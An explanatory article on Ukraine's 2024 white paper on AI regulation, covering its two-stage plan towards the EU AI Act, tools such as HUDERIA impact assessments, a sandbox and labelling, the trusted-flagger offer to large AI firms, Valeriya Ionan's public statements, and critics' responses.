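# Valeriya Ionan and Ukraine's 2024 white paper on artificial intelligence regulation

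## How Ukraine arrived at a two-stage plan, 2020 to June 2024

The *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* (2024) is a consultation document of about thirty pages from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, which was created in 2019. The ministry proposed regulating artificial intelligence (AI) in two stages. Companies would first spend two to three years preparing with voluntary tools. Ukraine would then adopt a binding law modelled on the AI Act of the European Union (EU), which it hopes to join. The white paper has no legal force. The ministry described it as analytical material, not a public policy document under Ukraine's law on law-making. The US Agency for International Development and UK Dev, the British aid programme, supported the work.

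Mykhailo Fedorov, then deputy prime minister and minister of digital transformation, wrote the foreword. Oleksandr Bornyakov, one of his deputies, spoke for the paper at its launch on 25 June 2024 and was the only official quoted in the ministry's statement that day, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine* (2024). Valeriya Ionan, a deputy minister since 2019, was responsible for European integration at the time. According to the Atlantic Council's profile *Valeriya Ionan*, she coordinated Ukraine's position on the digital and media chapter of the EU accession talks. The government dismissed her in May 2025, as Interfax-Ukraine reported in *Cabinet dismisses Dpty Min of Digital Transformation for European Integration Ionan* (2025), and she became an adviser to Fedorov.

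The two deputies also divided the work at a later meeting in Brussels, where EU and Ukrainian officials compared their laws on digital policy and media. Ionan chaired the session for Ukraine and Bornyakov presented the part on AI, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Digital Drive Moves EU Accession Forward*. The white paper relates to both deputies' responsibilities because it is a plan for AI that ends in the adoption of EU law.

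### From Strasbourg to the roadmap

Ukrainian officials took part in international talks on AI law before there was much public debate at home. In 2020 and 2021 Ukraine sat on the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU. The committee's task was to judge whether European legal rules on AI were necessary and feasible. Ukraine also took part in the successor committee, which drafted the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments that join this treaty undertake to keep the use of AI compatible with those principles, but have considerable freedom in how they do so.

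The ministry wrote in the white paper that when these discussions began, governments were considering two alternatives to a special law. They could issue advice on the ethical use of AI or rely on existing laws, above all those on personal data. The ministry judged that by 2024 the EU and a significant number of countries had come to favour binding rules.

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets heavy obligations for "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Lighter disclosure duties apply to chatbots and some other systems, and few or no obligations apply to most other software. Unlike the Framework Convention, the Act places duties directly on the companies and public bodies that develop or use AI. It applies directly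 in member states, but a candidate country has to write its content into national law, which is called transposition.

Public discussion in Ukraine began in 2023, and that October the ministry published its roadmap, *Дорожня карта з регулювання штучного інтелекту в Україні* ("Roadmap for the regulation of artificial intelligence in Ukraine"). According to the ministry's announcement, *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), businesspeople, scientists and educators on the ministry's expert committee on AI helped write the roadmap, and the committee arranged a strategy session with Ukrainian AI companies. The brief roadmap already outlined the white paper's plan of two to three years of measures outside legislation, followed by gradual adoption of the AI Act. The ministry wrote that Ukraine would "sooner or later" have to implement the Act as a condition of European integration.

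The ministry called this order of steps the "bottom-up approach", meaning a movement "from smaller to larger", from voluntary tools to law. *Roadmap for AI Regulation in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, instead explains the term as broad consultation with business, universities and civil society, which the ministry also carried out. Fedorov used the term in the ministry's sense in *Ukraine's AI road map seeks to balance innovation and security*, an article for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He argued that rapid regulation of a fast-moving field is always risky, so the preparatory phase would have no mandatory requirements or penalties.

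The ministry's roadmap listed five goals. The white paper keeps three: competitive businesses with access to global markets, the protection of human rights, and European integration. It no longer lists building Ukraine's brand as a digital nation or creating a culture of self-regulation as separate goals, though it keeps self-regulation as a method. The ministry gave the three goals equal priority and admitted that they conflict. More safeguards for citizens mean more obligations for whoever builds or uses AI, and the ministry wrote that no approach could fully protect both rights and innovation. It proposed its own balance for civilian uses only, since the plan leaves defence unregulated.

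In a Kantar Ukraine survey cited in the white paper, 45% of respondents thought that Ukraine needed a law on AI, 14% opposed one and 41% were undecided. Support was somewhat higher among people with higher education (51%) and those with above-average means (53%). The ministry did not say when the question was asked or describe the sample. Kantar's 2023 polls, cited elsewhere in the paper, were online surveys of 1,000 people aged 18 to 55 in cities of at least 50,000 inhabitants, so they left out older people and the countryside. If these results are representative, supporters of a law outnumbered opponents by about three to one, and public hostility to regulation does not explain the delay.

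### The case for waiting

The ministry began by arguing that AI regulation lacked precedent. Legislators who wrote rules for online shopping could extend principles from ordinary trade law, and those who wrote data protection law could revise rules dating back to the time of handwritten hospital files and library catalogues. AI in its present form had no offline counterpart. Algorithms were familiar, but in the ministry's view their use had not yet had much effect on society or on people's rights, so there was little regulatory experience to draw on. Because Ukraine would be "starting almost from scratch", the ministry considered the idea of being among the first countries to regulate "somewhat bold and misguided" and thought it better to learn from the mistakes of others.

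This is a reasonable argument against inventing a Ukrainian law. It is weaker against the law the ministry actually wanted, because a country that copies the AI Act can reuse the EU's drafting. Such a country can still benefit from waiting to see how the Act works and whether the EU changes it. The EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, as Ekonomichna Pravda reported in *Щось пішло не так. Перше у світі регулювання штучного інтелекту відтерміновують* ("Something went wrong. The world's first regulation of artificial intelligence is being postponed"), which supports the ministry's case for waiting. *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, by the Kyiv lawyers Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026), calls the ministry's approach pragmatic, partly because of uncertainty about the Act.

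The ministry based more of its case on the need for a regulator. It argued that a ban and a right to go to court would achieve little by themselves because digital harms repeat quickly. If an AI system discriminates against a group of people, it may treat one person after another in the same way until somebody with the power to stop it does so, and a court judgment comes too late for most of them. The ministry compared this with removing illegal material from the internet, where child abuse images harm the victim again each time they are viewed and waiting for a court decision has proved ineffective. A single unfair automated decision can also lead to further violations of a person's rights in other areas. An AI law would therefore need an authority able to intervene in real time.

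Ukraine had no such authority, and the ministry thought it extremely unlikely that the country would find the money and people for one during the war. The white paper compares Ukraine with the United Kingdom, which intended to spend 10 million pounds on strengthening its existing regulators for AI alone. The ministry wrote that Ukraine could not set aside a comparable sum, or even one in proportion to its circumstances. The UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership* shows that the British money was for training and preparation. It was part of a package of more than 100 million pounds for regulators and AI research. Ukraine would have to found a new body, so the comparison, if anything, understates the difficulty.

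The British figure is still weak support for the claim. The ministry did not estimate what a Ukrainian regulator would cost, and 10 million pounds is a small sum even for a poor country's state budget. The ministry wrote that the money was impossible to find given the "current priorities of the state", which suggests it was judging what should come first in wartime as much as calculating what the country could afford. The other obstacles it named do not depend on the British figure. Parliament would have to pass a separate law on the authority's powers, and Ukraine would need to find enough specialists to staff it.

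The ministry therefore concluded that adopting the AI Act at once was "virtually impossible". If the state could not keep track of offending companies, it could not fine them or ban their products, and unenforced penalties would protect no one. The ministry expected better results from companies preparing in advance, and hoped that officials would learn to supervise AI by helping them. In the meantime existing law would continue to apply, including the right under data protection law to protection from automated decisions with legal consequences. Whether this approach protects people better than an imperfectly enforced law depends on how many companies prepare voluntarily, and in June 2024 the ministry had expectations about this but no evidence.

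### The case for following the EU

The ministry rejected the option of writing Ukraine's own AI law mainly because the country was seeking to join the EU. It argued that Ukrainians were dying for their European choice and that it had "no moral right" to obstruct that choice to give one part of the digital sector an economic advantage. It also expected the EU's AI Act to become one of the world's most effective mechanisms for protecting human rights. The ministry reported that most of the businesses it consulted understood the decision, though some were sceptical of the EU's rules.

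The economic argument relies on the "Brussels effect", the spread of EU rules to places where no law requires them. Companies that sell in both the EU and less strict markets often meet the EU standard everywhere, because the EU market is too large to give up and running a separate version of a product for each market is expensive. The AI Act also applies directly to foreign companies that place their systems on the EU market. Ukrainian exporters would have to comply with it either way, and an identical law at home would give them one set of rules to follow instead of two. Fedorov added in the foreword that identical legal regimes would attract investment.

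But if exporters will follow EU standards anyway, a national law would mainly affect firms that sell only in Ukraine, which would take on new costs without gaining access to any market. How much this matters depends on how many Ukrainian AI companies aim to sell abroad. The ministry believed that most do, and contrasted Ukraine with the United Kingdom and Japan, which have large domestic markets and no accession commitments.

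A study of the Ukrainian AI sector counted 94 companies (43%) with headquarters in Ukraine and 125 (57%) with headquarters abroad. The ministry took this to show a "predominant focus" on international markets. But the location of a company's headquarters is poor evidence of where it sells, since a firm may register in the United States to be near investors and still have its customers in Kyiv. The figures also don't separate the EU from the rest of the world. That matters for a decision to copy EU law, because a company whose customers are American gains little from complying with the AI Act.

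The study has other limits. According to the ministry's summary, *Ukraine ranks second in the number of AI companies* (2024), the study drew on company rankings, expert comments and a survey of 350 specialists and 42 representatives of education, business and investment. The summary counts 243 AI companies, 24 more than the headquarters figures cover, and contains no figures on sales or exports. The Kyiv Post noted that the study includes firms such as the digital bank Monobank, which uses AI but not obviously at the core of its product, and that it gives the value of the tutoring platform Preply in billions of dollars, while other sources give it in millions.

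The ministry's belief that Ukrainian AI companies mostly work for foreign markets is plausible, but the headquarters data do little to establish it. The IT Ukraine Association's *Ukraine AI Industry Map* provides better evidence. It reports that leading companies such as Preply and the writing assistant Grammarly earn 70 to 90% of their revenue outside Ukraine, and that 70% of agricultural technology companies are oriented towards exports. These figures do concern markets, but they cover well-known firms and one branch of the sector, and they also do not single out the EU. The white paper's count of companies that make AI products jointly with others or supply components for them (34, or about 15%) is also more relevant than the headquarters figure. An EU company would hesitate to work with a Ukrainian partner that ignored the Act, since regulators could penalise the joint product. This is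 a real reason to prepare for EU rules, but it applies to a minority of the sector.

### What the EU asked for in April 2024

Accession was a stronger reason, and it became stronger still in April 2024, two months before the white paper appeared, when EU representatives held an "explanatory" meeting with Ukraine and Moldova. Moldpres explained in *Meetings of explanatory screening continue in Brussels* (2024) that at such meetings European Commission experts present EU law to candidate countries and answer questions, and that in a later round each candidate shows how far its own law already conforms.

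According to the ministry's account in the white paper, the EU side said that Ukraine must transpose the AI Act before it joins, and should not leave AI unregulated in the expectation that the Act would apply automatically on the day of accession. By then, Ukraine would also need a supervisory body with enough experience to apply the rules. The Framework Convention would not be an acceptable substitute for the Act, even though Ukraine had helped to draft the convention.

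In the roadmap, six months earlier, the ministry had guessed that the EU's requirements would arrive around the time Ukraine began implementing the Act, but they came while the preparatory stage was still getting under way. They also limited the argument from wartime poverty, because Ukraine could not yet afford a regulator but now needed one to join the EU. The EU set no dates for particular provisions to take effect, however, and the ministry took this as room to introduce the Act in parts. Drafting could begin as soon as the EU gave the Act its final approval, and the more demanding obligations and the regulator would follow later.

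## What the June 2024 paper proposed for the years before a law

The ministry called the document a white paper but declined the legal form that goes with the name, stating in a disclaimer that it is not a public policy document. Ukraine's law on law-making classes white papers as "analytical documents of public policy". *Путівник по законодавству* ("Guide to legislation"), by the Research Service of Ukraine's parliament, lists them in that category with green papers, impact assessments and outlines of draft laws.

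The choice made little practical difference in June 2024. Parliament had adopted the law the previous August, but its main provisions take effect only twelve months after martial law ends, according to *Lawmaking on New Foundations*, an analysis of Ukraine's administrative reforms. The white paper imposed no duties on companies and gave them no right to the help it described, and the ministry could change its plans without asking parliament.

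The ministry gave the public three months to comment, by e-mail or online form, and reserved the right to extend the period. It planned to revise the text afterwards and hoped the final version would become an agreed guide for the state and business, so that companies would know what rules to expect. To prepare companies for the coming law, it proposed an impact assessment, a sandbox, a legal advisory platform and a labelling scheme. It also proposed soft law, meaning guidance and voluntary commitments that no authority can enforce. The ministry called all these tools a "starter kit" and expected to add more.

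### The impact assessment, the sandbox and the advisory platform

The human rights impact assessment comes first because the sandbox and the advisory platform both depend on its result. It is a set of questions and follow-up questions for rating a product's effect on human rights as low, medium or high. Companies could use it on their own products, and the state could use it on software it makes or uses. Since the future Ukrainian law would grade its requirements by risk, as the EU AI Act does, a company needs to know its level of risk to work out what to prepare for.

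The rating would then help decide who enters the regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme in which companies develop or test products with official help. The ministry planned to check products there against all future requirements, using the AI Act as the basis. It did not expect to have the resources for every applicant, so it would favour products with a medium or high impact and consider other criteria, such as social significance. Small and medium-sized firms and start-ups would get some preference. The sandbox would also be open to other industries, including blockchain.

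Companies left out could turn to the legal advisory platform. It would offer recommendations based on a product's impact assessment, and the company's own lawyers or compliance staff would carry them out. Law firms could do some of the work free of charge.

This design directs scarce official help towards the products most likely to hurt someone. But it relies heavily on each product's risk rating, and the ministry did not settle who would make the final decision on that rating. Companies could assess their products alone, or with state help if they used the sandbox or the platform. They would have a reason to overstate the risk if they wanted a place in the sandbox, or to understate it if they wanted to reassure customers.

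Officials needed the practice too, because the ministry considered rating AI risks harder and more expensive than the assessments companies already make under data protection law. The ministry also hoped to learn how many Ukrainian products fall into each level of risk. Wide use of the assessment might show this, but the sandbox cannot, since it would select the riskier products from firms that volunteer.

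### HUDERIA, the method the ministry meant to adapt

The ministry planned to adapt foreign work for the assessment. It wrote that Ukraine would join a pilot of a similar method that the Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence was developing for the Framework Convention. Neither the English text nor the Ukrainian original names the method, but the ministry's web page *Regulation* identifies it as HUDERIA. The timetable on that page lists Ukraine's participation in the pilot for 2023–2024 and the adaptation for Ukraine for 2024–2026.

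HUDERIA is a structured method that companies and public bodies can use to identify how an AI system could harm people's rights, democratic processes or the rule of law, and to decide what to do about it. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, drafted the original proposal at the request of the Ad Hoc Committee's policy group. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the methodology on 28 November 2024, five months after the white paper appeared, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers approved it on 26 February 2025. A year later, the ministers approved a first set of supporting materials with detailed questions and examples.

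The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) combines the two. HUDERIA is non-binding guidance. Countries that join the Framework Convention may use all of it, adapt parts of it or choose another method, as long as they meet the treaty's requirements for managing risk. The method has four elements, which users may reorder or apply in part.

| Element | What the assessors do | What they have at the end |
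|---|---|---|
| Context-based risk analysis (COBRA) | Describe the system, its data and the people it may affect; look for risk factors in its use, design and deployment; list the rights at stake | A first estimate of the risk, and a decision to stop the project, continue the assessment or skip the remaining elements |
| Stakeholder engagement | Identify the people most at risk and least able to influence the system; consider the blind spots of their own team; choose a way to consult | Information from affected people that confirms or corrects the first estimate |
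| Risk and impact assessment | Work out how each harm could happen, then judge how severe and how probable it is | An evaluation of each harm, from which to set priorities |
| Mitigation plan | Choose measures in order of preference: avoid the harm, reduce it, restore the person's earlier position, compensate | A list of measures, the people responsible for them and, where appropriate, ways for affected people to seek a remedy |

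Severity covers how serious the harm is (scale), how many people it affects and for how long (scope), and how far those people can return to their earlier position (reversibility). The first element also includes "zero questions" about whether anyone should build or use the system at all, such as whether an existing process would solve the problem better and whether good enough data exist. After the mitigation plan, assessors repeat the review whenever the system, its data or its surroundings change significantly, until the system goes out of use.

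The ministry's plan relies on low, medium and high ratings, which HUDERIA does not supply. The Council of Europe lets authorities or project teams decide how to combine severity and probability, using a numerical score, a matrix or a set of rules. It suggests that they consider both grave harm to a few people and slighter harm to many. Ukraine would therefore have to set its own thresholds, and the white paper contains none. A rating also would not determine how the AI Act classifies a product, since the Act's high-risk category depends largely on a system's purpose. However, the Council of Europe aimed to make HUDERIA compatible with the impact assessments that the Act requires, so a company could probably reuse much of the work.

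### An illustration: software that ranks job applicants

An imaginary company in Lviv with fifteen employees has trained software on an employment agency's past hiring decisions. The software reads CVs and ranks applicants for the agency, which handles about 10,000 applications a year.

The team begins with the context. The Council of Europe uses recruitment as an example of a function that can do serious harm in any sector, even though it is not a safety-critical field. The training data are also a concern, because if recruiters used to pass over women for technical jobs, the software may learn to do the same. The rights at stake include equal treatment, privacy and fair access to work. An unfair rejection can deprive someone of a livelihood, and the agency can't easily undo it once another person has the job. The number of people affected is moderate by the Council of Europe's examples,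 which range from a few users to more than 50 million. The probability of harm depends partly on how closely recruiters follow the ranking. The team also considers whether a simpler system, such as a checklist of required qualifications, would be enough.

Suppose the team decides to continue. It consults groups whom the old hiring decisions may have disadvantaged, such as women returning from parental leave and veterans with disabilities. It then tests the software on pairs of similar CVs and finds that career breaks lower an applicant's rank more than they should. To mitigate this, the team plans to retrain the software, have a recruiter read every CV before it is rejected, and let applicants ask for a second look. Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact* also mentions adjusting the algorithm and adding human controls as measures for biased recruitment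 software.

This product would presumably rate high on the ministry's scale, although the lack of thresholds makes that uncertain. A high rating would make it a candidate for the sandbox, and the company's small size would help. If it got in, officials would check for bias and also for the AI Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as technical documentation and human oversight. The company would learn what it still had to change before selling in the EU. If the sandbox had no room, the company would get advice based on the same assessment through the advisory platform. That advice might be to keep records of its training data, repeat the bias test every few months and name a person responsible for complaints. A law firm might help draft the documents.

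Either way, the company could ignore the advice and keep selling the software in Ukraine, and applicants could rely only on existing law.

### Labels, guidance, codes and a portal

The company could also label its software. By labelling the ministry meant publishing structured information about how a system works, which is different from marking a picture or text as AI-generated. A developer would fill in a web form and receive a visual label for its website, with access to the details as open data. The form would cover seven elements:

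- how the developer prepared and annotated the training data;
- the main algorithms and their risks;
- the range of decisions or outputs that the system can produce;
- measures to protect personal data;
- the part people play in checking the results;
- information that helps people interpret the results;
- measures to reduce bias.

The ministry compared such a label with the ingredients list on food. Food producers generally have to list their ingredients, but the AI developer would decide how much to disclose, partly to protect its intellectual property. The ministry proposed no check on the accuracy of the information and said a label would not be a certificate or permit. The developer of the recruitment software could describe its training data in one sentence or in ten pages. A customer would have to read the disclosure itself to learn anything useful, and a vague one might still earn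 the developer some of the trust the ministry expected labels to create.

The ministry expected companies to ask what they should do until the law arrived, and it meant to answer with guidance. General recommendations would address problems common to most uses of AI, perhaps with separate versions for public bodies and private firms. Sectoral recommendations would cover fields such as health care, journalism and law enforcement. When the white paper appeared, there was already sectoral guidance on the responsible use of AI in the media, the first of its kind, and advice on human rights and personal data, which the ministry, the Ombudsman's office and an EU-funded project had presented in February 2024. In the ministry's *Artificial intelligence and human rights* (2024), Bornyakov described that advice as part of a plan to promote the technology while creating safeguards to keep it "under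 human control".

The ministry acknowledged that guidance could not replace a binding law, but said it had no "better tool" for the time being. It expected the sectoral recommendations to become more important once there was a law, because companies would need advice on applying general rules to their own field. This is reasonable, since the AI Act cannot spell out every case, and a hospital and a newspaper face different problems even when the same article applies to both.

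Voluntary codes of conduct would go further than guidance because companies would sign them. The ministry offered to draft a code if the industry asked for one, but did not want to set up a self-regulatory body or impose a culture of self-regulation from above. Concern for their reputation would lead companies to keep their promises, but only if someone noticed when they broke them. The ministry had not decided how to monitor this. Because it lacked the power to demand reports, it suggested periodic voluntary reports or quarterly meetings of the signatories and asked readers for other ideas.

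The last tool was the Responsible AI Centre, a website where companies would carry out the impact assessment, label a product, sign a code or apply to the sandbox. It would also offer the guidance documents, news about the coming law and a course for the public on using AI safely.

According to the ministry's website, the sandbox was due to launch in 2025–2026, and work on adapting HUDERIA would run from 2024 to 2026. The sandbox could therefore open before the ministry had finished adapting HUDERIA, the method for choosing the sandbox's participants. The ministry could have used a provisional questionnaire in the meantime, but it did not mention one.

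Most of the benefit to citizens would be indirect. The ministry reasoned that the more products on the market already met parts of the future law, the better protected people would be. Besides the EU market, companies would have other reasons to take part, since they could save on legal advice, show foreign partners and donors that they used AI responsibly, and stand out from competitors. These reasons are weakest for a firm that sells only at home, needs no foreign money and has customers who don't care how its software works.

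### The offer to large AI platforms

One proposal in the white paper addressed harm that people were already suffering. The ministry invited large AI companies to cooperate with "trusted flaggers", an idea from the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. A person who believed that the use of AI on a platform had violated human rights, in breach of the platform's terms of use, would complain to a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation (NGO). The NGO would examine the complaint and either reject it or pass it directly to the company, which would give it priority. Users would get a faster answer, and companies would have fewer complaints to sort. Two NGOs with experience in digital rights, Digital Security Lab and the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, had given preliminary agreement, but the ministry named no platform that had done so.

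The idea fits the ministry's view that digital harms recur too quickly for the courts. It needs no new law or regulator, and the NGOs know the field. But the Ukrainian version would be much weaker than the European one. Under the Digital Services Act, a national authority appoints trusted flaggers, and platforms must by law prioritize their notices about illegal content. Under the ministry's proposal, the company would promise to review complaints sooner and then judge them by its own terms.

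The ministry nevertheless made a large claim for the scheme. It wrote that four agreements, with OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business AWS and Google, could cover about 84% of possible human rights violations. The number comes from a December 2023 study by the research firm IoT Analytics, which divided the world market for generative AI models and platforms into shares of 39%, 30%, 8% and 7%, with 16% for everyone else. The first four add up to 84%. (The ministry's text refers to five major players, but its chart shows only four shares besides "other".)

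The 84% figure is the four large companies' share of the market. It equals their share of violations only if all suppliers cause violations in proportion to their size. If the four companies cause violations at half the rate of the others per point of market share, perhaps because they spend more on safeguards, they account for 72% of violations in this market. At a fifth of the others' rate, they account for 51%, and at twice the rate, 91%. The ministry offered no evidence about how the rates compare.

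The figure also leaves out most of the AI that the ministry was worried about. Generative AI produces text, images and other content, while the white paper's main examples of discrimination are automated decisions on jobs, loans and state aid, which companies and public bodies often make with other kinds of software. The shares are also global rather than specific to Ukraine. In the January 2024 Kantar survey that the ministry cited, face recognition came up about as often as ChatGPT among the AI products that Ukrainians had used, at 34% and 33%.

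Even in the market the study measured, an agreement would only give people somewhere to complain, and they can't complain about a problem they don't know about. If the Lviv company's software ranks an applicant near the bottom, the applicant will probably never learn why they received no invitation. If the company built the software itself, neither OpenAI nor Google could correct the decision.

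## Ionan's public account and the responses of others, 2024 to 2026

Ionan does not appear to have commented publicly on the white paper, its tools, its timetable or the EU AI Act. Her interviews and articles from 2025 and 2026 are mostly about what the state can do with AI, especially in public services. Fedorov and Bornyakov made the public case for the two-stage plan.

### Ionan on AI in government

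Ionan was still deputy minister for European integration when she gave an interview to the German newspaper Handelsblatt. GovStack, an initiative that helps governments build digital services, republished it on 26 February 2025 as *Interview with the Deputy Minister for European Integration of Ukraine*. Most of her answers were about Diia, the state's app and portal for public services. Ionan said Ukraine used AI for chatbots, automated support and services that anticipate what citizens need. She hoped Ukraine would use AI in every sector, "from defense to education", but did not discuss rules for any of these uses.

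By September 2025 Ionan was an adviser to Fedorov. That month she appeared on the business podcast Technovation. The notes for the episode, *Valeriya Ionan on Ukraine's Digital State Vision, Diia, and Innovation During War* (2025), list Diia, drone production and the national innovation strategy among its topics, but not AI regulation.

Ionan also spoke as an adviser in Google's *From Crisis to Digital Power*, an undated interview in the company's magazine FORWARD. She called AI "a national strategic foundation" and said Ukraine wanted to be among the top three countries in the world in developing and using it by 2030. She did not say how to measure this. Bornyakov announced the same goal at a conference in Strasbourg in 2025, according to Digital Watch. *UkrAIne*, a Ukrainian conference presentation from the same year, limits the goal to AI in the public sector. This much smaller ambition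 fits most of Ionan's examples, which included reviewing legal documents and assisting with personnel work. She also praised Google's wartime help, including cybersecurity tools and grants for start-ups, but did not mention the agreement on human rights complaints that the ministry had invited Google to sign.

Ionan's fullest account of AI in government is *The agentic state*, an article for the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe. It had appeared by June 2026, when D'Anieri (2026) quoted it in *The West can learn from Ukraine's AI future vision beyond the battlefield*. Ionan was then advising both the minister of defence and the digital ministry. Her article argues that AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks as well as answer questions, could find suppliers for the state, watch continuously for corruption and deal with the bureaucracy on a citizen's behalf.

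This article comes closest to discussing regulation. Ionan wrote that governments must decide what to build themselves, what to open to the market and what to regulate, or risk leaving these decisions to outside platforms with different interests. She also wanted governments to approach AI "not through rigid control" but by adapting quickly. Her example was Ukraine's rapid move of critical systems to the cloud in 2022, and she did not call the AI Act or any other law too rigid. She also did not explain what citizens could do if an agent wrongly refused them a benefit, although automated decisions on state aid are among the white paper's main examples of risk.

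Her second article, *Building the agentic state*, mostly reports the views of Bornyakov, who became acting minister of digital transformation in January 2026. It describes his principle of building something that works before writing a strategy. This resembles the bottom-up approach, but Bornyakov was talking about developing services, not the order in which to pass laws.

At a round table on AI ethics on 29 October 2024, Veronika Myltseva of the law firm Juscutum said that "Valeriia" shared the European representatives' view that AI regulation should involve various stakeholders. "Valeriia" could be Ionan, but the organiser's summary, StrategEast's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives no surname. The name is common in Ukraine, so there is no good reason to attribute the opinion to Ionan.

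### A consultation without published results

The three-month consultation began on 25 June 2024, so comments were due by about 25 September unless the ministry extended the deadline. NGOs could also use their responses to volunteer as trusted flaggers. Before publishing the paper, the ministry had presented its approach to EU institutions, European think tanks and national delegations to the Council of Europe's AI committee.

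The ministry does not appear to have published the responses, a summary of them or a final version. The Ukrainian text on its website is still marked "version for consultation". Ukraine's entry in the OECD's database, *White Paper on AI Regulation in Ukraine* (2025), describes the 2024 document as "a key AI policy framework" and mentions no revision. The country's contact point last updated that entry on 25 December 2025.

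By October 2025 the ministry was treating the draft as policy. That month its officials attended the European AI Board, where member states coordinate their application of the AI Act. They reported on "progress in implementing the AI White Paper", according to the ministry's *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025). The *UkrAIne* presentation calls the paper a public policy document, although the ministry denies this in its disclaimer.

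The ministry had promised a "commonly agreed guideline", but without the responses, outsiders cannot tell who agreed, who objected or whether any objection changed the plan. They also cannot tell whether anyone solved the problem of monitoring voluntary codes, on which the ministry had asked for ideas. The ministry held further discussions, including workshops on the AI Act that began in October 2025 with more than 150 participants, as it reported in *AI regulation* (2025), but those concerned the coming law. The opinions that are public come from articles, reports and meetings, not formal submissions.

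### Whether voluntary tools protect citizens

The Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law was a partner in the ministry's plan and one of the two NGOs that had agreed to act as trusted flaggers. But by August 2025, two of its lawyers thought voluntary measures were no longer enough. In *International Approaches to AI Development and Principles of Responsibility for Use*, Petriv and Spesyvtseva (2025) called guidance useful but wrote that the state's "primary task today" was to develop binding rules. They were most concerned about liability for decisions that AI systems make or carry out, and wanted the law to separate the duties of developers, providers, users and the state. They added that the Framework Convention, which they say Ukraine joined in 2025, requires states to ensure accountability for harm to human rights.

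In the white paper, the ministry replied that a state unable to track offenders could not punish them. It also expected well-prepared companies to protect people "much more effectively" than a law introduced too early. The first argument is a good answer to anyone who wants the whole AI Act at once, because the Act needs a supervisory authority. It is weaker on liability, since injured people can enforce liability rules in the ordinary courts. If recruitment software wrongly rejects an applicant, such rules could settle whether the employment agency or the developer must pay. Court cases would still be too slow to stop the software from rejecting others, as the ministry argued. But the prospect of paying damages would give companies a reason other than goodwill to prepare.

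Vitek (2025), in *Reviewing Ukraine's Whitepaper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, noted that the first stage of the plan relies heavily on the private sector because the state has few resources. Goodwill is important to the plan, and this stage offers the least protection from companies that see no benefit in taking part.

Petriv and Spesyvtseva recommended moving towards EU law voluntarily while passing narrower laws on urgent problems, as the United States does. They did not ask for the full AI Act immediately either. Their proposals included making political campaigns disclose their use of AI or deepfakes and adapting the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST for Ukrainian public bodies.

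The ministry accepted that other laws should settle some questions, such as who owns a work created by AI. But it warned against filling gaps in the future AI law with provisions from other countries, because these could make it harder to adopt the EU's rules. A disclosure rule for election campaigns should cause few problems, since the AI Act also has transparency requirements for deepfakes. A second risk framework could cause more if public bodies had to use it alongside HUDERIA.

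Some outside experts supported the ministry's tools. In *Advanced Technologies in the War in Ukraine*, a paper for the German Marshall Fund, Mysyshyn recommended impact assessments and regulatory sandboxes together with AI and data protection laws that match EU standards. The dispute is therefore more about which duties should already be binding than about whether the tools are useful.

In autumn 2025 the ministry launched Diia.AI, an assistant built on a Google model that can give citizens tax documents and other simple services. D'Anieri, who works for the Atlantic Council and admires the project, expects concerns about privacy and security to grow if Ukraine keeps introducing such products quickly.

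### Whether EU rules burden firms

Fedorov raised the opposite objection, that EU rules may be too strict for Ukraine. He had recommended identical legal regimes in the white paper's foreword. A year later, at a public event on 18 June 2025, he said that Ukraine lacked "a developed AI market like the EU that requires strict regulation" and would find it difficult to regulate AI in the same way. He accepted that businesses needed some legal framework and said a forthcoming AI strategy would address this in more detail, as NV reported in *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025).

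In the white paper, the ministry answered this objection by arguing that exporters must meet the EU's requirements anyway. It also proposed giving firms that sell only in Ukraine more time to prepare by delaying some provisions of the future law, probably those that impose obligations on the great majority of AI systems.

Fedorov's remark is also hard to reconcile with EU officials' statement to Ukraine in April 2024 that it must transpose the Act before joining. Ukraine can phase in the rules, but it cannot keep lighter ones permanently unless the EU relaxes its own. Vitek thought the EU's growing hesitancy about the Act might make alignment easier.

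Some business groups have supported alignment or focused on how to manage it. In its *Position paper on implementation of EU legislation in Ukraine* (2024), Poland's Union of Entrepreneurs and Employers described alignment as a shared vision of a competitive and secure digital economy, "not just about compliance", and asked for a smooth transition. Its members have their own reasons to favour common rules, because they already have to follow EU law and would otherwise compete with Ukrainian firms that do not. In September 2026 the AI committee of the IT Ukraine Association discussed with the ministry how Ukrainian companies could adapt to EU requirements.

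Several lawyers have also presented the plan favourably. Sergiy Barbashyn of the national bar association described Ukraine's approach to foreign colleagues in London in September 2024, according to UNBA's *AI regulation in Ukraine* (2024). Kozhukhar and Petrenko called it pragmatic, and Myltseva recommended HUDERIA to businesses as a way to adapt to EU rules. Lawyers know the subject well but also earn money from it, and Myltseva's firm, Juscutum, advises companies on HUDERIA. The lawyers' approval is not evidence that companies find the tools worth the time and expense.

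### The exclusion of defence

The ministry ruled out regulating AI in the defence sector. It argued that restricting military AI in Ukrainian law would only weaken Ukraine against Russia, which would not follow. It held that only international law could bring about responsible use, through a new convention or changes to existing ones, with an effective way to check that states comply. Fedorov wrote in the foreword that Ukraine should introduce more innovations that help to fight the enemy rather than limit military AI products.

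This argument is strongest against rules that would make weapons slower or less capable. Danylo Tsvok, who leads the Defence Ministry's AI centre, told AP (2026) that Ukraine had to make decisions faster than the enemy and that AI was "about our survival". Even a critic such as Mysyshyn considered a ban on military AI unrealistic because Russia was unlikely to hold back (*Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine*, The Cairo Review, 2025).

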